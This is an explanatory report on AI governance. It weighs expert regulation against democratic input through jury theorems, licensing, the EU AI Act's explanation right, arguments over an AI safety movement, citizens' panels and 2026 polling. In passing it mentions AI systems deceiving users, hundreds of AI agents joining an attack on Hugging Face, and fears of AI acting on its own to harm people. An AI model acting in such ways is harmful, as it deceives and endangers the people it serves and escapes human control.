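If 101 voters are each independently right with probability *p*, the chance that the majority is right is the sum of C(101, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(101 − *k*) for every *k* from 51 to 101, where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of 101. If each voter is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. With 1,001 such voters, the figure is 99.9 per cent. But if each voter is right only 45 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 16 per cent of the time, and the majority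 of a larger group is right even less often.

A few good judges can be as reliable as a large crowd. Five independent experts who are each right 70 per cent of the time reach a correct majority decision in about 84 per cent of cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* adds that adding less competent members to a group can raise or lower its reliability, because they reduce average skill but help to cancel out individual mistakes.

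Independence is the weak point. A secret ballot stops voters from copying each other's votes, but they still read the same news and share the same assumptions. One classic model represents this with an opinion leader whom others sometimes copy. Suppose that every member of a group copies one shared source half of the time and otherwise judges alone, and that the source is right exactly as often as the members are. No individual becomes any less accurate, but the group does:

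| Group | Each member is right | Majority is right, if independent | Majority is right, with the shared source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 voters | 55% | 84% | 55% |
| 5 experts | 70% | 84% | 75% |
| 101 experts | 70% | over 99.9% | 70% |

Suppose each voter follows a shared source half the time and otherwise relies on their own independent judgment, which is right 55% of the time. When the source is right, each voter is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.775, so the majority is almost always right. When the source is wrong, that probability falls to 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.275, and the majority is almost always wrong. The majority is therefore no more reliable than the source. Experts who share a source lose the benefit of numbers in the same way.

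Voters might all take their opinion of AI from one viral post. Experts often share the same training, employer or set of test results supplied by the developer. Nobody can say which group is more likely to be right about superintelligence, because neither has a record of past answers to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns that people who are usually right may be usually wrong on an especially misleading kind of question. Condorcet's jury theorem therefore doesn't show whether voters or specialists should decide, but it gives regulators a reason to consult people whose information doesn't come from the companies.

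### Being right and being in charge

Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct option the main metaphysical assumption behind these results. Some questions about AI clearly have a correct answer, such as whether a particular training method produces a system that deceives its users. But whether faster medical progress is worth a 1 per cent chance of extinction also depends on values. People who agree on every probability can still disagree about that, and a degree in computer science does not make someone a better judge of it.

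Supporters of expert rule can argue that citizens should set the goals and specialists should choose the means. This division of labour is reasonable, but goals and means are hard to separate, since an official who certifies a system as "safe" has already decided how much risk is tolerable. The division also requires citizens to know enough about the risk to say how much they would tolerate, which is a reason to inform them.

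David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, objects to expert rule even when experts know better. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he imagines someone answering a would-be ruler: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that knowledge gives others a reason to listen, but authority also needs a justification that the people subject to it could accept. Estlund grants that some citizens are more competent than others. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his argument, nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those left out could rightfully object to being ruled by the rest.

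AI is an unusually good example of Estlund's point. Soares and Huang disagree completely about the chance of extinction, so whoever decided which of them counted as an expert would settle much of the policy before the experts met. But Estlund does not think fairness alone justifies democracy, since a coin toss is also fair. He requires democratic procedures to do better than chance, so it still matters whether voters can judge the issue.

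His objection applies to companies that decide for everyone and to any council of experts that answers to nobody. It is much weaker against a regulator that a legislature created and can abolish, because that regulator's authority ultimately comes from voters. Many people seem to want such a body. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Social Europe, 2026) reports that majorities in all 11 countries surveyed in spring 2024 favoured an independent authority for generative AI. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to set limits on AI.

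### Safety without understanding

Licensing is the usual model for the protective claim. In the United States a new medicine goes through roughly these steps:

1. The maker tests the substance in laboratories and on animals, and sends the results and a trial plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before giving it to people.
2. Doctors try it first on a few dozen volunteers, mainly to learn whether it is safe, and then on hundreds or thousands of patients, usually comparing it with a placebo or an existing treatment.
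3. The maker submits its data, and the agency's own doctors and statisticians examine them. Inspectors may visit the factory.
4. The agency approves the medicine for stated uses and with stated warnings, refuses it, or asks for more evidence.
5. After sales begin, the maker must report serious side effects, and the agency can require new warnings or take the medicine off the market.

Regulators treat aircraft much like drugs. They approve the design, the factory and each finished aircraft, and they can order repairs to every aircraft of a type when investigators trace an accident to a defect. In both industries the maker has to show that the product is acceptable before anyone sells it, and somebody else checks, so patients and passengers don't need to understand chemistry or aerodynamics.

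A regulator needs to understand the product it regulates, but the makers often understand it better. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people after flight-control software that many pilots did not know about pushed the planes' noses down. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and the experts responsible for finding the fault missed it, as any passenger would have.

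The European Union's AI Act contains parts of this model. Developers of "high-risk" systems must write technical documentation to show that they comply. The Act's main list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit and border control, and for most uses on the list developers carry out the assessment themselves. An amending regulation that took effect in July 2026 lets the EU's AI Office inspect the premises of companies it supervises, order them to give access to their systems, and bring in independent experts. A company that refuses faces a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover. Makers of the largest general-purpose models have separate duties, but they do not need a licence to train one.

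Licensing superintelligence would be harder, because regulators could not count on learning from its failures as they do from drug trials and crashes. There is no accepted test for showing that a system more capable than its testers is safe. An agency could still refuse permission until such a test existed, which would amount to the ban that MIRI wants. The claim that expert regulators protect the public is therefore most convincing for the ordinary harms of AI, where they can observe failures and correct them.

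### The right to an explanation

Licensing protects people as a group but does not help a woman whose bank refuses her a loan based on a computer's recommendation. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 86*, she can demand from the bank, as the user of the system, "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can use it without understanding the software, and the bank does not have to disclose how every part of the system works.

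The AI Act's right to explanation has wide gaps. It applies only to uses on the Act's list, excluding critical infrastructure, and other laws may restrict it. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) describes exceptions for systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do preparatory work for a human assessment. A company can argue that its system falls under one of these exceptions and so avoid the duty to explain.

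Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already grant the same right, and data protection law often does. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that an automated score can count as an automated decision if it plays a determining role in the lender's decision. In 2025 the court confirmed that people subject to such decisions can demand an explanation of how the system used their data. AlgoSoc still sees a use for Article 86 where software only advises a human official, as in many benefit cases, or where it processes no personal data.

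It is unclear whether anyone can use the new right yet. The pre-amendment copy of *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives a starting date of 2 August 2026, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says that the amendments leave dates they do not address unchanged. But the rules that classify the listed uses as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, according to EUR-Lex. The Act will not apply to systems already in use by then unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

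European law thus departs from the purest version of the protective claim, because it assumes that people cannot defend themselves against a decision unless somebody explains it. But the explanation covers only one person's case, so no citizen can use Article 86 of the AI Act to ask a company why it decided to train a more powerful system.

### Risks that officials handled quietly

*Should AI safety be a mass movement?* claims that officials brought all the best-handled catastrophic risks under control without public pressure, and cites biological weapons and asteroid impacts as examples. It argues that most people will care about a remote and strange danger only after it has done severe and visible harm, which may be too late. Officials, it argues, are quicker to persuade and have their own motives to act, such as avoiding future controversies and preserving national power. Working with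 them, it adds, also makes it less likely that political parties will take opposite sides.

The author holds this view tentatively. The post concedes that climate activism has arguably succeeded even though most of the harm from climate change lies in the future, and that AI had become a political issue without much help from campaigners. The author has no firm opinion on whether mass movements generally do more good than harm.

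The examples of asteroids and biological weapons are weaker than they look. No company makes money from asteroids, so no industry opposed the astronomers who wanted to track them. Biological weapons did attract public attention, and they were not handled well. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, after thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah and people protested against chemical warfare in Vietnam. The 1972 treaty banning them has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after signing it.

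### Leicht's case against a movement

Anton Leicht, a fellow at Carnegie, makes the most developed case for keeping campaigners away from the subject. He worries that other grievances would take over a popular movement, and in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* he also argues that such a movement could not keep up with the policy, because experts keep changing their minds about which rules would help. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed limit on the computing power used in training, would by now be demanding something unworkable. A small group of specialists can drop such a demand, but a large movement tends to see the change as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because they could count deaths, whereas nobody can directly observe whether the risk of extinction is falling.

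Leicht also thinks that organising support can destroy its value. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, and he believes they did so because the opposition seemed genuine. He argues that politicians care little about 5,000 activists in themselves, but take them as evidence of a wider mood. If donors turn out to have recruited the activists, they are no longer evidence of that mood. He would prefer narrow groups that represent a real constituency, such as artists worried about copyright.

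In *Seductive Salience* (April 2026), Leicht separates policies that need public attention from policies that it would ruin. He argues that redistribution after heavy job losses could never pass without public attention, so people should prepare good proposals before the public demands action. Safety rules for the most advanced systems and international treaties must be so precise that a nearly right version could be worse than none, so he recommends reaching compromises on them out of public view.

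The strength of the case for leaving decisions to experts depends heavily on what one wants from government. Leicht acknowledges that public attention works very well for preventing things, and MIRI and ControlAI want to prevent superintelligence. He complains that AI safety has no overarching goal comparable to Britain's departure from the EU, but a ban on superintelligence is about as simple. He therefore disagrees with these groups mainly about whether stopping would be wise. In *Press Play To Continue*, he calls a pause "bad policy and worse politics". The reply *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* objects that he treats a pause as a new draw from a fixed set of possible futures, which would be foolish if the present one is better than average. Someone who expects a pause to improve the odds by giving researchers more time has no reason to see it that way.

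Leicht says the democratic objection to his strategy keeps him up at night. He answers that elected representatives may try to find a solution during their term, and that voters can then judge them on their record. This fairly describes representative government if voters know about the record and can still reverse the outcome, but neither is certain here. He also wants industry and its critics to use political spending to stop politicians from raising the most delicate issues, which goes well beyond trusting representatives to use their judgement. The low public attention he hoped for may also have ended already. The introduction to a later interview with him, ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, describes public attention to AI as far greater than six months earlier.

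### Experts' interests and regulators' need for support

Many of the people who know most about advanced AI earn their living by building it. Transformer quotes the researcher Daniel Filan as saying that if people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something was going wrong. A financial stake can lead an executive to play down a danger to avoid regulation, or to play it up to make the product sound powerful. Barrett regards the chief executives' recent warnings as misdirection, because the executives talk like bystanders to a danger they created themselves. Karnofsky discloses his family's interest in Anthropic, which helps readers weigh his advice, but they cannot tell from the disclosure which way the interest has pushed him.

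An independent agency would reduce this problem if it could hire people who understand the systems, and if politicians let it act. The history of the FDA suggests how much the second condition matters. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a medical officer there, repeatedly refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Kelsey protected Americans who had never heard of it, as the protective claim would predict. But a bill to strengthen drug regulation had been struggling in Congress, and it passed in 1962, after newspapers reported her story. Since then, drug makers have had to prove that their medicines work.

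Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First made a similar point about AI to Transformer, arguing that AI safety advocates would never match the industry's money and influence unless they allied with larger constituencies. Leicht rejects the comparison with poor campaigners fighting big tobacco, because supporters of AI regulation now have generous funding and access to policymakers. Yet he also advises companies to compromise soon, because an angrier public will otherwise force worse rules on them later. His advice implies that the experts negotiating policy get much of their bargaining power from voters.

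## What citizens conclude after studying AI policy

Jason Brennan's argument for epistocracy starts from the premise that voters know little about politics and have little reason to learn more. A mini-public removes much of that problem by having a small group of ordinary citizens, usually chosen by lot, study an issue and give a considered judgement. If its members still can't follow AI policy after days of study, the subject may be too hard for the public, but if they can, most voters lack time and information rather than ability.

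### How a deliberative poll works

James Fishkin, now at Stanford University, began developing the deliberative poll in the late 1980s and ran the first one in Britain in 1994, according to Colorado Politics (2026). An ordinary poll records what people think when someone happens to ask them. Fishkin wanted to find out what they would think if they had studied the question. A deliberative poll usually goes like this:

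1. Organisers draw a random sample of the population and survey its opinions and knowledge.
2. They give the participants a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal.
3. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups and choose questions for experts.
4. Experts with different views answer the questions in front of everyone.
5. Participants take the survey again.
6. A control group takes both surveys without deliberating.

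The control group is there because opinions can change for other reasons, such as a scandal in the news between the two surveys. Researchers subtract its change from the participants' change:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

Suppose support for licensing AI systems rises from 50 to 62 per cent among participants and from 51 to 55 per cent among controls. The estimated effect of deliberation is then 8 percentage points (12 − 4). This calculation doesn't show whether good arguments or a slanted briefing produced the effect.

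In October 2025 Stanford researchers ran a deliberative poll on AI regulation with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, and control groups of 273 and 67, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The proposals came from Colorado's Consumer AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the act required users of high-risk AI systems, such as employers and landlords, to manage the risks, assess the systems' impact and give consumers certain rights. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, consumer rights, and the legal responsibilities of companies that develop or use AI systems.

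Samples this small can reveal large differences of opinion but not small ones. If the participants were a simple random sample, a percentage based on all 202 would have a margin of error of up to 7 points, and one based on the 52 Coloradans up to 14. For a political party with a third of the national participants, the margin would be about 12 points. Changes in opinion are easier to detect than these figures suggest, because researchers can compare each person's answers before and after.

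The Stanford deliberation is limited mainly by its subject, the Colorado act, which dealt with predictive algorithms such as software that scores job applicants. Participants did not consider the most advanced systems or human extinction. Many people have applied for a job or a flat, so they know this kind of problem from experience, as the wearer in John Dewey's comparison knows where the shoe pinches. Even if the deliberation succeeded, it would not show that citizens can judge whether to build a superintelligence.

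Colorado also changed the law soon afterwards. In March 2026, a state working group unanimously recommended replacing it with rules that would require clear notice to consumers and divide liability between developers and users according to their part in the harm (The Colorado Sun, 2026). Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) traces the new bill to these proposals and describes a federal lawsuit and White House pressure as background.

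Brennan also complains that voters reason about politics like sports fans. Deliberation would be pointless if Republicans and Democrats simply repeated their parties' positions. Some evidence on this comes from the Program for Public Consultation (2025), which uses a simpler method. It explains an issue to survey respondents before asking for their views, though they do not meet or question experts. In August 2025, 35 per cent said they had read or heard little or nothing about the concerns it described. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* found that 79 per cent wanted programs that make important decisions about people to pass a government test before use. Support was 84 per cent among Republicans and 81 per cent among Democrats, so partisanship had not yet divided people on this question, at least after a short explanation.

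### Panels on agents, chatbots and daily life

In November 2025, eight months before hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, the Stanford lab held an online forum on agents with members of the public in the United States and India. Agents act with less supervision than the software covered by the Colorado act, so this forum came closer to the concerns of AI safety. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports that participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and accepted high-stakes uses if there were safeguards. That distinction is sensible, but somebody still has to determine whether the safeguards work, which is the hardest technical question.

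Companies have used the method too. In October 2023, Meta held a forum on chatbots with the Stanford lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy. It involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. One question was whether users should be allowed to use chatbots to help them form romantic relationships with other people (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024). People can give a company useful advice on that without knowing how to train a chatbot.

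A citizens' assembly in French-speaking Switzerland gave its members more freedom to choose their subject. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how 40 residents met for four days in November 2025 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. They spent the first weekend mainly hearing from experts and politicians and identifying problems. During the second they reduced eight groups of problems to five, set objectives, and drafted and voted on proposals. The organisers list 20, including:

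- a federal office for AI
- an independent body to check whether AI users follow ethical standards
- a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses
- a label for work made by humans
- more money for local sport and culture, so that people keep meeting one another

In a general message, the participants summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master" and asked for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself.

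The members had evidently understood enough to make specific demands, though several would need much more work before they could become law. They did not make loss of control one of their five main issues, although 63 per cent of the 734 residents surveyed before the assembly were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The opening lecture covered AI's history, how it works, the resources it needs, open models and Swiss projects. The members may have thought extreme risks were less pressing than jobs and copyright, or they may not have heard much about those risks.

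By the end of the assembly, participants reported a more favourable view of AI on average, and the change was statistically significant. There was no control group, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the assembly. But *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, reports a similar change after a forum in several countries. In Turkey, the share of participants who had used AI rose from nearly 70 to 84 per cent. Campaigners should not assume that learning more about AI will make people more hostile to it. However, these participants did not study extinction, and might have reacted differently if they had.

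The Swiss organisers promised to publicise the proposals and look for ways to bring them into policy debates, but no government had committed to adopting them.

### The Cambridge board

A citizens' panel in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had much more influence over a dangerous technology in the 1970s. Biologists had learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared they might accidentally create a new disease. In 1974 many of them endorsed a voluntary delay of the most worrying experiments. Most of the scientists who met at Asilomar in California the next year wanted the research to go ahead under safety rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much American research, then drew up guidelines with four levels of laboratory containment, from P1 to P4.

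*Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts that when Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, it announced a public meeting about the building work in a newspaper's classified section, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Few people came. Scientists worried about safety then invited a city councillor to observe Harvard's internal discussions, and in June 1976 a local weekly ran a cover story called "Biohazards at Harvard".

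The article reached Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting Harvard. He called public hearings and asked why the work could not take place in a P4 laboratory far from any city. Science for the People, a left-wing scientists' group that had campaigned on the issue, reported in *Current Opinion* that the council voted 5–4 in July for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise it, and later extended the moratorium.

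James Sullivan, the city manager, explained in a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976) how he had chosen the members. He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of scientists, writing that they were the people who disagreed about the danger and that it would be very hard to find knowledgeable ones who had not already made up their minds. He instead approached residents from different walks of life, including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a nurse, a member of a neighbourhood committee and a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board.

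These people were not a random sample, and some knew more about health than most of their neighbours. Spotts, in *Science, Technology, and the Public*, says none of the eight members was a scientist, but Sullivan's list includes two physicians, one an infectious disease specialist. Scheffler also names Sheldon Krimsky, an academic close to Science for the People, as a member.

The board had to decide whether P3 research might harm public health in Cambridge. It could hire consultants and ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for laboratory plans and safety reports. Over five months it cross-examined experts on both sides, as *A Controversy On Tape* recounts. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, then deliberated for 25 hours.

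In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research in P3 laboratories, under the NIH guidelines and some additional rules. The most important one required P3 experiments to use a weakened strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Dalton reported in *DNA, Eventually* that the board took this idea from a University of Michigan study. The board's chairman, Daniel Hayes, argued that the rule would add a precaution without causing researchers much trouble.

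Scientists on both sides of the dispute over the research thought the board had done well. George Wald, who opposed the research, praised the members for educating themselves and exercising "sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, who supported it, was also impressed. His only reservation was that the rules for P3 experiments were strict enough for P4 ones.

The board left the philosophical questions about genetic engineering aside, but it insisted that "the inner circles of the scientific establishment" should not weigh the risks and benefits alone. It thought its outside members had an advantage because they did not worry about whether the universities would lose money or staff under a ban. This supports the objection that experts have interests of their own, although the board reached much the same conclusion as most of the experts.

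In February the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban, then unanimously adopted the board's recommendations, with Vellucci voting under protest. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Councillor Barbara Ackermann said the city could not stop the work because scientists would do it "in their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town. People now make a similar argument against pausing AI development in one country.

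David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that Cambridge's rules forbade experiments the NIH allowed, and some Harvard biologists worked elsewhere until their own laboratory was ready. Companies feared the rules at first. But Biogen, an early biotechnology firm, chose Cambridge in 1980 partly because the city had already settled its argument and neighbouring towns might still have theirs. The Genetics Institute moved there in 1982 after protests in Somerville and Boston. *Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) concludes that strict regulation helped to keep the industry in the city. Being close to Harvard and MIT clearly helped as well.

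The Cambridge case is strong evidence that ordinary people can make reasonable decisions about a technical danger. It also complicates the choice between outreach and an inside strategy. The council would probably not have created the board without the newspaper story and the crowded hearings, but the board's members worked out the rules in months of patient study. Vellucci's speeches brought citizens into the decision, and the board rejected the ban he wanted.

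The comparison with AI is limited because the board had a narrow question to answer and NIH guidelines to amend, whereas there is no accepted safety test for superintelligence. Most of the debate was about accidents. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who did early recombinant-DNA research, told the Crimson that people had "completely ignored" the possibility of deliberate misuse. A panel on AI could also overlook the most serious danger if nobody asked about it.

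### Briefings, volunteers and scale

Whoever organises a panel can influence its conclusions by choosing the briefing and the experts. The Swiss assembly met at the EPFL AI Center, which helped pay for it, and one of the centre's professors gave the opening lecture. The assembly proposed, among other things, lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL as an example. That may be good policy, and participants rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11. But people can judge the fairness only of what they hear, and may not notice what is missing.

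This is the shared-source problem from the jury theorem. Forty people who rely on one lecture have much less independent information than forty people who use separate sources. The Cambridge board was better protected against this because it could seek its own evidence and question experts who openly disagreed. Organisers of a panel on extreme AI risk could let people with views as different as Nate Soares's and Jensen Huang's each choose some of the material.

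Volunteers may also differ from everyone else. The Swiss organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. About a tenth replied to the survey, and 177 people offered to attend for four days. From these volunteers the organisers drew 40 by lot, adjusting the odds to make the group more like the population:

| Group | University-level education | Political left (0–3 out of 10) | Political right (8–10) |
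|---|---|---|---|
| 734 survey respondents | 44.0% | 25.8% | 11.2% |
| 177 volunteers | 49.2% | 27.3% | 6.8% |
| 40 participants | 37.5% | 29.7% | 8.1% |

The volunteers were better educated than the respondents and less likely to be on the right. The weighted draw overcorrected the difference in education but only partly restored the share on the right. It could not correct for the volunteers' interest in AI or their willingness to give up two weekends. The table also cannot show how the respondents differed from the nine tenths who never replied. The organisers suspect that some of those who didn't reply felt they knew too little about AI.

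Even a perfectly representative panel would leave most voters as uninformed as before. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2025) write that broad participation, meaningful deliberation and political equality often conflict, a trilemma they credit to Fishkin. A small random panel gives everyone an equal chance of selection and gives its members time to think, but almost everyone is left out. Tessler and colleagues ask whether language models could help larger groups find common ground. If the topic were AI policy, those groups would be relying on a product of the industry they were discussing.

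Scale is a serious problem when these panels are used to defend mass campaigns. The Cambridge board heard 75 hours of testimony, while an advertisement lasts perhaps 30 seconds. The board's success shows that citizens can learn enough to judge a technical danger, but not that a campaign will teach them enough to do so.

Panels can still be useful without educating the whole electorate. The Context Institute makes this point about Danish consensus conferences, where about 15 lay people question experts and write a report. A group that small is a poor statistical sample, but it only advises officials and the public, who remain free to disagree. Lukensmeyer (2026) studied participatory projects in California, Kentucky and Colorado and found that people were willing to accept the results of well-designed deliberation. She warns, however, that representativeness and accountability are hard to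 achieve. In Cambridge, elected councillors took responsibility for the board's advice by voting on it, and residents who had not heard the testimony could still vote the councillors out.

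## What polls show, and how much AI weighs with voters

Politicians answer to voters, most of whom will never sit on a citizens' panel, so ordinary polls are a better guide than panels to the pressure on governments. Polls can measure which side people take and also salience, which is how much an issue weighs with people when they vote or act. American opinion on AI leans clearly toward caution, but few voters rank it near the top of their concerns.

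### Which way opinion leans

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. The respondents came from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling, and the margin of error was 2.9 points. As Labow reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. The pace worried 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans.

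About eight in ten respondents said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Responses hardly differed by party. But this doesn't show what respondents would give up to keep AI under control, because they could call as many goals important as they liked. About as many said it was important for the government to protect workers, and most said the same of limiting environmental harm and helping the economy grow. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.

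In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI development that manages potential risks and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose the careful approach, as Balara reports in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025). The wording probably helped the cautious side, since few people will tell an interviewer that they are against being careful. Even so, the result suggests that mentioning China does not by itself turn most voters against caution.

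CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. CBS News and the polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September 2026, within days of Dario Amodei's call for a global slowdown. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but respondents were also optimistic about scientific advances from AI. Their preference for slowing AI is closer to the position of the executives who favour pacing than to that of MIRI or ControlAI.

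The Future of Life Institute (2025) published a poll of American adults on "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI in October 2025, the month it began gathering signatures for a ban on superintelligence. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove the technology safe. If both questions went to the whole sample, more than a third must have supported both policies, because the shares add up to well over 100 per cent. A person can consistently want a pause now and slow development afterwards, but some respondents may have approved of anything that sounded safe. The two-thirds therefore cannot all be counted as people who would choose a pause over regulation.

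In a CNBC poll, 55 per cent of supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress works on regulations, and 27 per cent wanted a pause, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026). These are some of the voters least likely to favour a pause, so the result is weak evidence of opinion in the country as a whole. But it shows that people who accept regulation may reject a pause when they have to choose between the two.

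The Future of Life Institute also asked who should determine how advanced AI develops. Respondents most often chose international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, and AI companies came fourth, so people who want caution do not necessarily want to make the technical decisions themselves.

Opinion in French-speaking Switzerland leans the same way. In EPFL's survey, 63 per cent were very or extremely concerned about AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable. The American figure for human control is higher, at eight in ten, but this does not show that Americans are more worried, because they were rating the importance of a government goal rather than their own concern.

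### Whether concern is growing

The best evidence of a trend comes from repeating one question. The Pew Research Center (2026) asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both:

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
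| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern jumped 14 points in the months when ChatGPT spread and the first prominent warnings about extinction appeared. It then stayed level for three years, during which MIRI and several other groups shifted to public outreach. The polls are a poor test of that outreach, because someone can be relaxed about AI in daily life and still fear superintelligence. But they provide no evidence that organised outreach has made Americans in general more worried about AI.

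These surveys all took place before the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings of September 2026, but two other polls fall on either side of those events. In February 2026, 63 per cent of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). AP-NORC found almost the same share, 64 per cent, in late September. The polls differ in that 16 per cent of Pew's respondents were not sure, while nearly all of AP-NORC's chose an answer about the speed. That difference could hide a small change, but a surge of alarm would probably have been visible.

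Some narrower judgements have become more negative. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of respondents who think the government is not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 to 74 per cent, and the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54 to 64 per cent. Gallup (2026), which works with Bentley University to survey Americans, reports that attitudes became less favourable in 2026 after improving for two years, especially among young adults.

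By contrast, figures from the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that works on public awareness of AI, suggest that concern about loss of control fell from 67 to 36 per cent. The two percentages are comparable only if the surveys asked the same question, with the same answer choices, of the same kind of sample in the same countries. Otherwise, the 31-point drop should count as unconfirmed. A real drop of that size would also be hard to reconcile with the CBS poll, in which most Americans feared that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

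### How voters rank AI

In the last weeks before the congressional election of 3 November 2026, AI ranked near the bottom of American voters' priorities. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites an October poll by the New York Times and Siena University in which less than 1 per cent of voters called AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Gallup's respondents ranked AI tenth of eleven issues, ahead only of climate change.

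The exit polls seem to contradict this. In NBC's, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial factor (23 per cent) or a major one (33 per cent) in their vote for Congress, as Lundry reports in *Data Center Doldrums* (2026). The same people also rated other issues, however:

| Issue | Crucial or major factor |
|---|---|
| Government corruption | 90% |
| Cost of living | 89% |
| War in Iran | 74% |
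| Immigration enforcement | 73% |
| AI and data centres | 56% |

These shares add up to 382 per cent, so if everyone rated all five issues, the average voter called almost four of them crucial or major. An issue can therefore be a major factor for most voters and still come last. Both results may be accurate, because someone who cares most about the cost of living and somewhat about AI would be counted in the exit poll's 56 per cent but not in the 1 per cent who named AI in October.

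Polls that ask for one top issue miss voters who rank AI second, and a second-place issue can still decide a vote between candidates who agree on the first. Asking voters to rate issues one at a time lets them call every issue important. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, avoided both problems by asking people to compare issues directly. In its *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), AI ranked 30th of 40 issues in March 2026 but was rising faster than any other. The firm did this work for a climate campaign that wants data centres to be a political issue, so its low ranking of AI is more persuasive than it would be from a data-centre company.

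CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but this may not be independent confirmation of NBC's figure. Asianet Newsable's *Voters Send Sharp Warning As Economic Anxiety Shapes Outcomes* (2026) reports that the research firm SSRS carried out exit polls for a consortium of large American media companies, so NBC and CBS may have used the same interviews. The AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters found that about one in four called AI data centres crucial, which is close to NBC's 23 per cent. Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most voters in the AP poll said the country's top issue was the economy or the state of democracy.

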